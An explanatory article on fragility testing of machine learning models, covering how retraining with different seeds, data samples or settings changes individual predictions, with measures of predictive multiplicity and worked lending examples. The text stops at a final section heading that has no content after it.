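# Fragility testing of deep learning models by retraining

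## What fragility testing is and why equally accurate models disagree

Fragility testing checks a deep learning model before anyone relies on it. A developer trains the same model many times, changing only choices that should not matter much, and measures how much the predictions for individual cases and the explanations of those predictions change. If two training runs produce models that give the same people very different predictions, the developer has a problem that the usual accuracy figure will not show.

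A mortgage lender might train a neural network to approve or refuse applications, then retrain it on the same records with the same settings, changing only the random seed, a number that has nothing to do with lending. The new model might be exactly as accurate as the old one on the same test applications, but refuse some applicants the old model approved and approve others the old model refused.

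The name and the proposal come from Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a Bank of England staff working paper. Using credit card customers' records, they found that changing the seed was enough to shift a network's predictions, and they urged developers to run such simulations before deployment. The paper presents their research, not Bank policy. They use "fragility" to describe a model, whereas Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, used the word for the financial system as a whole.

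### What happens in a retraining run

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters). The facts about an applicant enter a first layer of simple units as numbers. Each unit multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed curve to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer, until a last unit gives a score. The lender approves the application if the score reaches a cut-off called the decision threshold. The network's architecture is how many layers it has, how many units are in each and how they connect. Deep learning is the use of networks with several layers. A network for a job like the lender's can be small. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, trained one on 277,478 Californian home-purchase applications. It passed 538 input numbers through layers of 256 and 128 units and had roughly 171,000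 weights.

Training finds values for the network's weights, which start out small and random. The training program compares the network's scores on a batch of past cases with the known answers, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this batch after batch, usually for several passes through the data, called epochs. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into shifts, and the learning rate sets how large the shifts are. Settings like these, chosen before training begins, are called hyperparameters.

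A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The seed therefore fixes the network's starting weights and the order of the training cases. Kumar and colleagues note that even with the same seed, the software does not guarantee identical results across versions or machines. The training pipeline is everything that turns data into a model: data preparation, architecture, hyperparameters, optimiser and seed. A retraining run is one complete execution of the pipeline, and it produces one model.

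Developers have good reasons for some of these choices and none for others. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) sorts the choices by whether a developer makes them with a purpose, by convention or arbitrarily, and its standard example of an arbitrary choice is the seed. A lender has no reason to prefer seed 42 to seed 43, so if the two seeds produce models that disagree about a loan applicant, the lender cannot justify using one model's decision over the other's.

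### Why the data allow many models

Suppose that in the lender's past records, people with high incomes nearly always had large savings too. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only savings will then fit the records about equally well. They will also do equally well on the test applications, because those come from the same source. But they will disagree about an applicant with a high income and no savings, and the records include too few such people to show which model is right.

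D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a set of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. A network with more weights than training cases is in much the same position, but models with few weights can have this problem too. The income model and the savings model need only a weight or two each, and thousands of past records may still fit both equally well.

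Equally accurate networks can also disagree because many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. The error can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a set of weights and the height is how badly that set fits the data. Training starts at a random position and moves downhill. For a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, the landscape normally has a single lowest point, and training ends there wherever it starts. A network's landscape has many valleys of about the same depth, and the starting weights and the order of the training cases determine which one training reaches. Some valleys are equivalent, because swapping two units within a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. Others contain models that treat some cases differently.

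The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with about the same, near-minimal error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same events. In an experiment described in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), he trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, using new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

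Even linear models can be about equally accurate and still disagree. Breiman's simplest example is the search for the best linear equation that uses five out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best. Breiman worried that each of these equations would give a different explanation of which variables matter.

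For a lender, the more pressing worry is that similarly accurate models may make different decisions about the same applicant. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for the existence of models with similar overall performance that predict differently for individual cases. The Rashomon effect can occur without predictive multiplicity, since two models may use different inputs and still make the same prediction for everyone in the data. Marx and colleagues count a model's performance as similar if its error rate exceeds that of the best model by no more than a stated amount, called the performance tolerance and written ε. The models that qualify form the comparable set, which much of the literature calls the Rashomon set.

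Underspecification is the corresponding fault in the training pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data, meaning cases from the same source that were not used in training. They distinguish this from a flaw that improves a model's predictions on such data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in those images, so a retrained network would probably rely on it too.

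### How far two equally accurate models can disagree

Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. When two models give yes-or-no answers on the same cases, exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. If each model has an error rate of e, their error rates add up to 2e, so they can disagree on at most a fraction 2e of the cases.

The exact figure depends on how many errors they share. Let b be the share of cases that both models get wrong. On those cases they agree, so b drops out of each model's errors, and the disagreement rate (the share of cases on which they give different decisions) is 2(e − b). For two models that are each 90% accurate on the same 1,000 applicants, and so each wrong about 100 of them, this gives:

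| Applicants both models get wrong | Applicants on whom they disagree | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 180 | 18% |
| 0 | 200 | 20% |

Every row is compatible with the same two accuracy figures. Accuracy measures how many errors a model makes but not whom they affect, so it gives little information about agreement. The row with ten shared errors shows the overlap expected if the two models erred independently. Retrained models usually share many of their errors because some cases are hard for any model, but a developer has to measure how many.

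The ceiling still holds when there are more than two possible answers, but the exact formula does not, because two models can then both be wrong on a case and still disagree. If the second model's error rate is slightly higher than the first's, the ceiling rises by the difference. Marx and colleagues prove that a model whose error rate is within ε of the best model's can differ from it on at most 2e + ε of the cases, where e is now the best model's error rate.

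They also show that real models can reach the ceiling. In their example, four linear models classify 100 people, who fall into four groups of 25. Each model gets a different group wrong and the other three right, so each has an error rate of 25%. Any two models disagree about 50 of the 100 people, which is exactly 2e. For every person, one of these equally accurate models gives the opposite answer to the other three.

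On real data, the ceiling can be far higher than the disagreement actually found. Marx and colleagues trained linear models to predict rearrest from records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The best model was wrong about 32.7% of the training cases. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the ceiling is about 66%, yet the competing model that differed most from the best one changed only 17% of the predictions. However, 44% of the people would get a different prediction from at least one competing model. Across eight such datasets, this share ranged from 4% to 53%, which could not have been predicted from the error rates, since they all lay between 31% and 38%.

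Models can also make the same decisions while producing different scores. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two models that give the same yes-or-no answer in every case, although one puts a person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40.0%. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would charge that person very different rates depending on which model it used. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), two models for selective college admissions had similar overall performance but placed 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the score range. Some of those applicants will have had similar scores that fell on either side of a boundary. The models were also trained on different data, one on a single year of applications and the other on two, so the figure does not measure the effect of changing only the random seed.

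### Telling retraining variation apart from its neighbours

A fragility test retrains the model and checks whether its output for the same case changes. Input robustness tests instead keep one trained model and alter the case, for instance by adding noise to an image or changing one detail of an application, to check whether the output changes more than it should. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A model's output may change smoothly with every small change in income, yet retraining may still move the boundary between approval and refusal. Both tests are likely to flag an applicant close to the decision threshold, which is one reason people confuse them.

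Language models' answers can also vary without retraining. A trained language model usually picks its words at random from a set of likely ones, so the same weights can give different answers to the same question. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) reports seven runs over the same 572 CVs, in which the shortlist changed by up to 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and up to 30% for GPT-6 Luna. Some of this change came from ties at the cut-off, because the models scored on a coarse scale. Testers can measure this randomness by asking one trained model the same question repeatedly. If they don't, they may attribute the variation to retraining.

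An ordinary credit network uses no randomness after training, so the only remaining source of variation is the arithmetic of the machine that runs it. The effect can be tiny. When Zhang and Chu kept their mortgage network's weights fixed and switched to the faster, coarser arithmetic of several graphics chips, at most six of the 69,370 decisions on test applications changed. Low-precision formats that also round the weights changed more decisions, up to 1,601 for one model on one dataset, so it makes sense to keep the format constant when comparing retrained models.

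The outcome itself is also uncertain. Whether a borrower will repay depends partly on things that no application form contains, such as a factory closing two years later. Ganesh and colleagues separate this irreducible uncertainty from the error that comes from learning from a limited sample, which better data and better algorithms can reduce. Suppose ten retrained models all put a borrower's chance of default at 40%. The outcome is uncertain, but retraining doesn't change the prediction. If the ten models instead give figures from 5% to 60%, the spread shows that the prediction for this borrower depends on the training run, but not how predictable the borrower is. Near a decision threshold, even models that closely agree about the risk can lead to different decisions. If a lender refuses everyone at 40% or above, a shift of half a percentage point between seeds can reverse the decision on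 the first borrower.

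## Choosing what to vary and which models to count

Before retraining, a tester has to decide what to change between runs and how accurate a retrained model must be to count as an alternative to the one the lender wants to use. Either choice can make the same pipeline look stable or fragile.

| What the tester changes between runs | What the lender learns |
|---|---|
| The random seed | Whether another run of the same pipeline would have decided differently about an applicant |
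| Nothing, with every seed fixed | Whether the lender can reproduce its own model |
| The sample of training records | Whether the decision depends on which past customers happened to be in the data |
| Data preparation, such as how to fill gaps in the records | Whether the decision depends on a cleaning step that nobody thought about much |
| Hyperparameters | Whether an equally reasonable setting would have given another answer |
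| Architecture | Whether an equally reasonable network design would have given another answer |

### Random choices within a training run

Besides the starting weights and the order of the training cases, the seed often controls augmentation, which randomly alters training examples (for example, by flipping an image). It may also control dropout, which switches off random units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. To find out which of these matters, a tester can give each one its own seed, then retrain while changing one seed at a time.

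Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, ran an early experiment of this kind. Their network had 14 layers and sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, into ten categories with about 90% accuracy. They trained 100 models for each source of randomness and measured how often pairs of models disagreed:

| What varied | Average disagreement rate |
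|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 10.7% |
| Arithmetic of the graphics chip's software | 10.5% |
| All four | 10.7% |

Varying all four together produced no more disagreement than varying one. Summers and Dinneen then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313) and kept everything else fixed. The models still disagreed on 10.6% of the images. Each training step starts from the weights that the last one left, so a tiny difference leads to slightly different weight updates, and these grow into large differences over thousands of steps. In a linear model, which has no layers between input and output, the same change altered no test predictions.

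The network's design mattered far more than the source of randomness. All sources together gave 20.1% disagreement for a six-layer version of the network and 4.8% for an 18-layer one. The pattern was weaker on the easy task of reading handwritten digits, where the tiny change to one weight caused about half as much disagreement as all sources together.

Later experiments found that some sources of randomness cause more disagreement than others. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer network on the same photographs, five times per condition. When everything varied, two models disagreed on about 8.0% of the images. Using the same starting weights for all the models cut this to 5.7%, but using the same data order left it at 7.9%. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon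 Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 models per condition on three tabular datasets and two image datasets. Varying the starting weights often led to more disagreement than varying the data order or dropout, even though fewer of the models came close enough to the best one to count as comparable.

A tester who varies only the data order may underestimate how much retrained models differ. The safest default is to let one seed control every random choice, as in the lender's ordinary retraining, and to vary the choices separately only when someone needs to know which ones cause the differences.

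### Hardware and software with every seed fixed

Even on one machine, fixing every seed does not guarantee the same model. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) explains that a chip that adds many numbers in parallel may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which most developers use to train networks, work this way. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) describes two other causes. Software that loads data with several parallel processes can change the order of the training cases even when the seed is fixed. Training software may also time several methods for the same calculation at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can differ from run to run.

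Pham and colleagues measured the combined effect in 2,304 training runs of six image networks, in sets of 16 identical runs. With every seed fixed, the accuracy of their largest network still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Its accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, a difference of 11 images out of the 21 camels in the test set. This was the largest gap they found for any class in any software version they tried. The accuracy of their smallest network varied by only 0.1 points with fixed seeds, compared with 10.8 points when the seeds were not fixed.

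Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured how many individual predictions changed between runs, which accuracy ranges do not show. Models trained on CPUs with the same starting weights and data order were identical. On GPUs, they disagreed on 3.7% of the images, a little under half the disagreement with nothing fixed. Summers and Dinneen found that the GPU's software alone caused as much disagreement as any other source. The effect evidently depends on the network and the equipment, so a tester should include a few runs with every seed fixed. Most software has a setting that forces repeatable arithmetic. In Summers and Dinneen's test, this setting slowed the operations by about 15%.

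### Training data, hyperparameters and architecture

Retraining on a different sample of records tests how much a model's predictions depend on which cases it learned from. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) distinguishes between models that may disagree because they were trained on separate samples from the same population and models that disagree despite having the same data. A lender rarely has spare samples, so testers usually imitate them by bootstrapping. They draw records at random from the training set and put each one back before the next draw, so some records appear several times and others not at all.

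Resampling changes the training data, which should influence the model, so it goes beyond the narrowest idea of a fragility test. But an applicant has little reason to accept a refusal that depended on which of several thousand similar customers happened to be in the file. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that data sampling, starting weights and hyperparameter choice all markedly affected measured performance.

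Data preparation can matter as much. Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2026), in *Data as a Lever*, studied neighbouring datasets, which are the same size and differ in only a few records. Filling in missing values by two different methods produces such a pair. In data for predicting income, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24% depending on the method. They had deleted the values at random themselves and designed two of the methods to reduce or increase conflict, so ordinary methods may differ by less. Defaults are rare in credit data, so developers often balance it by copying defaulters' records, generating similar ones or discarding some of the other customers' records. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Balancing, Filtering, and Complexity on Predictive Multiplicity*, treated balancing as a source of predictive multiplicity in its own right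 and examined ten balancing methods on 21 datasets.

For hyperparameters and architecture, the tester needs a list of settings that the developer would have been willing to use. A learning rate a hundred times too high will change the predictions, but nobody would have chosen it. The tester can draw the list from the records of the developer's search for good settings, which show which ones performed about as well as the winner. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) warned that even a minor change to the architecture could alter a network's predictions dramatically.

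### Finding out where the variation comes from

The quickest test gives each run a new seed, a new sample and new settings. It shows how much an applicant's prediction could have changed in total, but not why. The cause matters because the lender can look for a reason to prefer one value of a hyperparameter, but there is no reason to prefer one seed over another.

A nested design separates the effect of the seed from the effect of the setting. The tester picks several settings and trains models with many seeds within each. Seeds are not matched across settings, because the same seed produces different starting weights in a two-layer network and a three-layer one. For yes-or-no decisions, the tester compares how often two models disagree when they share a setting with how often they disagree when their settings differ. If the rates are 6% and 9%, the seed alone accounts for 6% and the change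 of setting adds three percentage points.

For scores, the tester can split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Averaging over seeds does not remove their effect completely, so the averages for different settings differ partly by chance. The correction is:

setting variance = variance of the setting averages − (average variance between seeds ÷ seeds per setting)

Suppose a tester trains models with 20 different seeds in each of five settings. One applicant's predicted risk has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between seeds within a setting and 3 points between the setting averages, so the variances are 16 and 9. Seed variation contributes 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 to the variance between the averages, which leaves 8.2 for the settings, or a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. With only one seed per setting, the tester would expect a variance of about 24.2 (16 +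 8.2) across the five runs and could not tell how much of it came from the settings.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, used a two-level design on networks that generate images. They trained 25 models with different seeds and had each one generate ten sets of images. They scored each set by FID, a measure of how closely a collection of generated images resembles real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model. They then varied one source of training randomness at a time:

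| What varied in training | Standard deviation of the score between models |
|---|---|
| Random noise added at each training step | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Data order | 0.221 |
| All three | 0.438 |

If the three sources were independent, their variances would add and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.50. The measured figure is lower, so the sources overlap, and removing one would reduce the total by less than you would expect from its row. Dufour and colleagues also retrained with every seed fixed. The weights still differed by 5–6%, but the FID score hardly changed. Individual images may still have changed, because FID describes a whole collection of images.

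When a model's answers are sampled randomly, a retraining study also needs repeated measurements of one trained model, as Dufour and colleagues included. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports how consistently researchers could label problems as difficult from a language model's sampled answers. Labels from models trained with different seeds overlapped by 0.751, where 1 means identical. Labels from two measurements of the same trained model overlapped by only 0.798. Measurement noise alone thus reproduced about 81% of the disagreement that appeared to come from retraining.

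A tester can also switch each source of variation on and off and compare the resulting sets of models, as *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) proposes. The result may depend on how the other sources are fixed. Bhojanapalli and colleagues guarded against this by repeating each condition with five different sets of starting weights and five data orders.

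### How much worse a comparable model may be

Some retrained models will be less accurate than the best, and the performance tolerance ε determines which of them enter the comparable set. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives two ways to apply ε. The tester can compare every model with a baseline model, or retrain many times and keep every model that meets a stated performance threshold. For a lender about to release a model, that model is a natural baseline.

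A loose tolerance inflates the result because a worse model has to disagree with a better one. If one model makes ten more errors per 100 cases than another, they must differ on at least ten of those cases. The limits for a best model with 90% accuracy follow from this and from the ceiling of 2e + ε that Marx and colleagues proved:

| Tolerance | Accuracy of the worst model admitted | Least it can disagree with the best | Most it can disagree with the best |
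|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 point | 89% | 1% | 21% |
| 2 points | 88% | 2% | 22% |
| 10 points | 80% | 10% | 30% |

In the last row, the first ten percentage points of disagreement reflect only the second model's lower accuracy. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree on up to 40% of cases.

The tolerance can also be too tight, since a test set measures accuracy only approximately. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) suggests basing the tolerance on the upper end of a confidence interval around the lowest error measured. With 90% accuracy on 1,000 test cases, a 95% interval extends about 1.9 points either way, so a tolerance of two points would be reasonable. With 10,000 cases, the interval extends about 0.6 points. A model within the tolerance is still not an alternative if the lender would have refused to release it, for example because 88% accuracy was too low.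 Repeating the calculation with a second tolerance shows how much the answer depends on that choice.

Applying the same performance bar to two pipelines can make the one with noisier data look more stable. Noisier data usually go with more predictive multiplicity, but Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi found the opposite when they applied one fixed bar to neighbouring datasets. When the two classes (repaid and defaulted, for example) overlap more in one version of the data, models make more errors on it and fewer of them pass. Removing models can never increase the share of people on whom any two disagree. They argue that the bar should stay fixed when the task is the same, which makes sense for a lender whose standards do not depend on how it filled in missing values. But the tester should report how many models passed, and compare equal numbers of models from each pipeline.

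### What happens when the tester resamples the data

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) tested whether retraining on the same data finds most of the conflict between models' predictions. They mainly used decision trees, which apply a series of checks to a case and predict from the results. In every condition they varied the trees' depth, the rule for choosing checks and the random seed.

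In their first experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues used artificial data in which half the cases belonged to a middle group with random labels, either label being equally likely. They took the true conflict ratio (the share of models on the minority side) to be 0.5 in that group and zero elsewhere. They trained 10,000 trees on the same 8,000 cases, and the trees largely agreed even in the middle group. When each tree was trained on 8,000 new cases, the trees split about evenly there. Just 200 trees, each trained on a bootstrap sample of 800 cases, came close to the same result.

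This "true" conflict is the randomness of the outcome. A deep tree can memorise the labels of its training cases, so its predictions change when new data bring new random labels. A pipeline that gave the middle group the same answer in every run would do badly in this experiment, even though its decisions would be stable.

The second experiment used records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, to predict whether people had jobs. Each condition had 253 trees, trained on the same 7,000 records, on bootstrap samples of 2,800 or 4,200, on records with added noise or a missing variable, or on 7,000 new records each. Trees trained on the same records again disagreed least. Bootstrapped trees disagreed strongly on even more cases than trees trained on new data did, probably in part because the bootstrap samples were small. A draw of 4,200 from 7,000 with replacement contains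 only about 45% of the distinct records, and models that learn from fewer records tend to vary more. A tester can reduce this effect by drawing as many records as the training set contains, which captures about 63% of them.

Both experiments used a tolerance of ten percentage points. The best tree in the survey data was about 77.6% accurate, so a tree with 67.6% accuracy counted as comparable. Always guessing the more common answer would be right about 53% of the time. In the artificial data, the best tree was 78.2% accurate, although the highest expected accuracy for any model is about 75%, because a model can only guess in the middle group. The extra three points came from picking the luckiest of thousands of trees on one test set. A tester can avoid this by choosing the comparable models on one group of cases and measuring their disagreement on another.

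Frohnapfel and colleagues answer part of this objection in the paper's supplement, where they repeated the survey experiment with neural networks and with XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, at a tolerance of two points. Varying the data again uncovered more conflict in both. They then compared bootstrapping with unchanged data for five types of model on a range of datasets, including credit card and loan data, and bootstrapping found more conflict in nearly every case. In this comparison they set each tolerance loosely enough for at least 200 of about 2,000 models to qualify, so qualifying doesn't show that a lender would accept a model. There is good evidence that a test on unchanged data misses some conflict, but the amount it misses for trees can't be used to estimate the amount it misses for a particular network.

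Another experiment checked how well a few hundred models can represent the full comparable set. For small trees with yes-or-no inputs, the TreeFARMS algorithm can list every tree within the tolerance. On the COMPAS rearrest data, it found over two million trees, and for 52.0% of the people, at least two of those trees gave different predictions. Frohnapfel and colleagues trained 500 trees in the ordinary way on bootstrap samples and found such disagreement for 48.0% of the people. This close match may not carry over to neural networks, because the best tree in the comparison ended in only three possible outcomes and no one can list all the comparable versions of a neural network.

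### Common mistakes

A fragility test has to change the seed between retraining runs. Some developers keep it fixed, get the same predictions and wrongly call the model stable, when they have shown only that the computer can repeat a calculation. On ordinary processors, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found a disagreement rate of exactly zero with the starting weights and data order fixed, and about 8% when both varied. Recording the seed is still useful for audits and for finding bugs.

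The opposite mistake is to count models that never finished learning. In one set of 16 runs by Pham and colleagues, the best run of a network for reading handwritten digits reached 99.0% accuracy, but four runs ended below 20%. Those four models appear in 54 of the 120 possible pairs, so an average over all pairs would mostly reflect failed training. The tolerance removes such models from the comparable set, but the tester should still report that a quarter of the runs failed. Failures may be more common in some applications than others. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, in which time-series forecasting models had nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers.

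Undertrained models are harder to spot when a tester shortens training to save money. Pham and colleagues found that even with every seed fixed, repeated runs of one network took from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds to reach their best version. A time limit that suits the fastest run would stop the slowest less than halfway to that point. Each run should therefore use the same stopping rule as the model the lender plans to release, such as ending when accuracy on a separate set of cases stops improving.

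## Measuring how much predictions change

After training, the tester runs all the models on the same test cases and stores the results in a table with one row per case and one column per model. Only models in the comparable set get a column. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) calls this table the prediction matrix. Every measure of prediction variation summarises the matrix, and comparing two columns shows how two models differ.

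Storing the scores as well as the decisions is useful because the scores cannot be recovered from the decisions, and a lender that later moves its decision threshold will need them to work out the new decisions. Once the tester has chosen the comparable models, none of the measures below needs the true outcome, so a lender can also calculate the per-case measures for new applicants, years before it learns who repaid.

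### Measures based on decisions

Suppose B models each decide about an applicant, and k of them approve.

| Measure | Formula | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate of two models | Cases they decide differently ÷ all cases | How many decisions would change if one model replaced the other |
| Flip rate of a case | 2k(B − k) ÷ (B(B − 1)) | How likely two randomly chosen models are to disagree about this applicant |
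| Conflict ratio of a case | The smaller of k and B − k, divided by B | What share of the models is in the minority |
| Ambiguity | Cases with a conflict ratio above δ ÷ all cases | How many applicants have a decision that depends on the choice of model |
| Discrepancy | Largest disagreement rate between the lender's model and any other comparable model | How many decisions a single replacement could change at worst |

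The flip rate is the share of model pairs that disagree. If k of B models approve a person and the other B − k refuse, then k(B − k) of the B(B − 1) ÷ 2 pairs disagree. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use one minus the flip rate, which they call self-consistency. They trained 100 logistic regressions on different samples of the COMPAS rearrest data. All 100 agreed about one person and split about evenly over another. They then trained 101 random forests (each a collection of decision trees) on resampled data. About half of the people in the test set had a flip rate above 0.3. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so which prediction they received was close to a coin toss.

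The flip rate and the conflict ratio always rank applicants in the same order, and each can be calculated from the other. With B models and a conflict ratio of c, the flip rate is 2c(1 − c) × B ÷ (B − 1). The conflict ratio is easier to explain to an applicant or a manager, and its maximum is 0.5 for any even number of models. The maximum flip rate is slightly higher, at 0.56 with ten models and 0.505 with 100. The flip rate has the advantage that its average over all cases equals the average disagreement rate over all pairs of models.

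Marx and colleagues introduced ambiguity and discrepancy, defining both relative to a baseline model. A person counts towards ambiguity if any comparable model contradicts the baseline's prediction for them. If the baseline is one of the models in the matrix, this gives the same figure as ambiguity with δ = 0. Frohnapfel and colleagues added the cut-off δ because the original measure does not distinguish between a person whom one model in a thousand would refuse and a person over whom the models split evenly.

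### An example with five applicants

Ten comparable models, numbered 1 to 10, decide about five applicants. Model 1 is the one the lender plans to use.

| Applicant | Approvals | Models that refuse | Conflict ratio | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| C | 7 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.3 | 0.47 |
| D | 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| E | 0 | All | 0 | 0 |

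For applicant C, seven models approve and three refuse, so 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree, a flip rate of 0.47. The mean flip rate over the five applicants is 0.24. Working from the columns gives the same answer. Comparing 45 pairs of models on five applicants makes 225 comparisons, and the models disagree in 9 + 21 + 25 = 55 of them, or 24%.

Ambiguity is 3/5 at δ = 0, because at least one model disagrees with the majority on each of B, C and D. It falls to 2/5 at δ = 0.25, because only one model in ten would have refused B.

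Discrepancy is only 1/5, because model 1 approves everyone except E and each of the other models differs from it on at most one applicant. But the number of approvals each applicant receives does not determine discrepancy. Suppose model 10 were the one that refused B, and models 8, 9 and 10 were the ones that refused C. Every applicant would have as many approvals as before, so the conflict ratios, the flip rates, ambiguity and the average disagreement rate would all stay the same. But model 10 would now refuse B, C and D, so discrepancy would be 3/5. A lender that wants to know how disruptive a replacement model could be therefore has to compare whole columns.

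### Finding the worst case

Ambiguity at δ = 0 and discrepancy both describe extremes, and a sample of retrained models may not include the most extreme models. For linear models, Marx and colleagues could search all possible models. To measure ambiguity, their program took each person in turn and looked for the most accurate linear model that gave this person the opposite prediction. If that model's error rate was within the tolerance, the person counted toward ambiguity. To measure discrepancy, the program looked for the model within the tolerance that agreed least with the baseline.

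They then measured the same things in the way most developers would. They trained 1,100 linear models with ordinary software, varying only how strongly training penalised large weights. On the COMPAS data with a tolerance of one percentage point, the results were much lower:

| | Full search | 1,100 trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 44% | 10% |
| Discrepancy | 17% | 7% |

Marx and colleagues conclude that training an ordinary set of models can reveal predictive multiplicity but can't rule it out. For a neural network, the tester's figures for ambiguity at δ = 0 and discrepancy are therefore lower bounds. The gap between such a bound and the true value can be smaller than it was for the 1,100 linear models. The 500 trees that Frohnapfel and colleagues trained on COMPAS data showed nearly all the ambiguity in the full set, perhaps because each tree had its own bootstrap sample of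 the records, whereas the linear models differed in only one kind of setting.

It can also be reasonable to ignore some of the extremes, because the full search includes any model within the tolerance, even one that ordinary training would almost never produce. A lender that wants to know what would have happened if it had trained its model again is better served by models from its own pipeline.

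### Measures based on scores

A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk needs to know how far the scores move. The simplest measure is the range from the lowest to the highest score a case receives, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* calls the viable prediction range. One odd model can stretch the range, so Miller and Blume use the width of the interval that contains the central 95% of the scores:

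interval width = 97.5th percentile of the scores − 2.5th percentile

With 100 models, the interval leaves out roughly the two or three highest scores and the two or three lowest. With only ten, it covers almost the full range.

Testers can also compute ambiguity and discrepancy for scores. They first choose a change large enough to matter in practice, such as five percentage points if that would move a borrower to another interest rate. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose score differs from the baseline's by at least that much in at least one comparable model. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose scores differ by at least that much in any single comparable model.

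Scores can move a lot without changing any decision. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is 20% or more. One applicant has an average score of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between models. The scores will run from about 25% to 75%, yet practically every model refuses. Another applicant averages exactly 20%, with a standard deviation of only half a point, and about half the models refuse. What matters for the decision is the distance from the threshold, measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and there are many models, the flip rates are:

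| Distance of the average score from the threshold | Models in the minority | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.003 |

Miller and Blume found the first situation in GUSTO-I, data from a large clinical trial of heart attack treatments. About 7% of the patients died within 30 days, and the threshold for classing a patient as high-risk was also about 7%. The networks' scores varied most for patients with a high predicted risk. Those patients were so far above the threshold that much of the variation didn't change their classification. A doctor might still be uneasy about a risk estimate that depends so heavily on the training run.

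*Rashomon Capacity* gives an example of the second situation, scores of 49% and 51% on either side of a 50% threshold, and proposes a measure that uses all the probabilities a model gives, including when there are more than two possible answers. The calculation looks for a central prediction that lies as close as possible to those of the individual models, and works out their average distance from it. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Models can have unequal weights in the average, and the calculation uses whichever weights make the result largest. If that result, in bits, is C, then:

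Rashomon capacity = 2 to the power of C

The capacity is 1 if all the models give identical probabilities. It reaches its maximum, the number of possible answers, if each answer has at least one model that is certain of it. With two possible answers, only the lowest and highest scores affect the capacity, so it contains no more information than the range and is harder to interpret. Scores of 49% and 51% give 1.0002, scores of 9.3% and 40.0% give only 1.07, and scores of 10% and 90% give 1.44. A lender with a yes-or-no outcome can leave it out. It is more useful for a classifier with dozens of categories, where no single range describes the differences.

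### Image classifiers and chest X-rays

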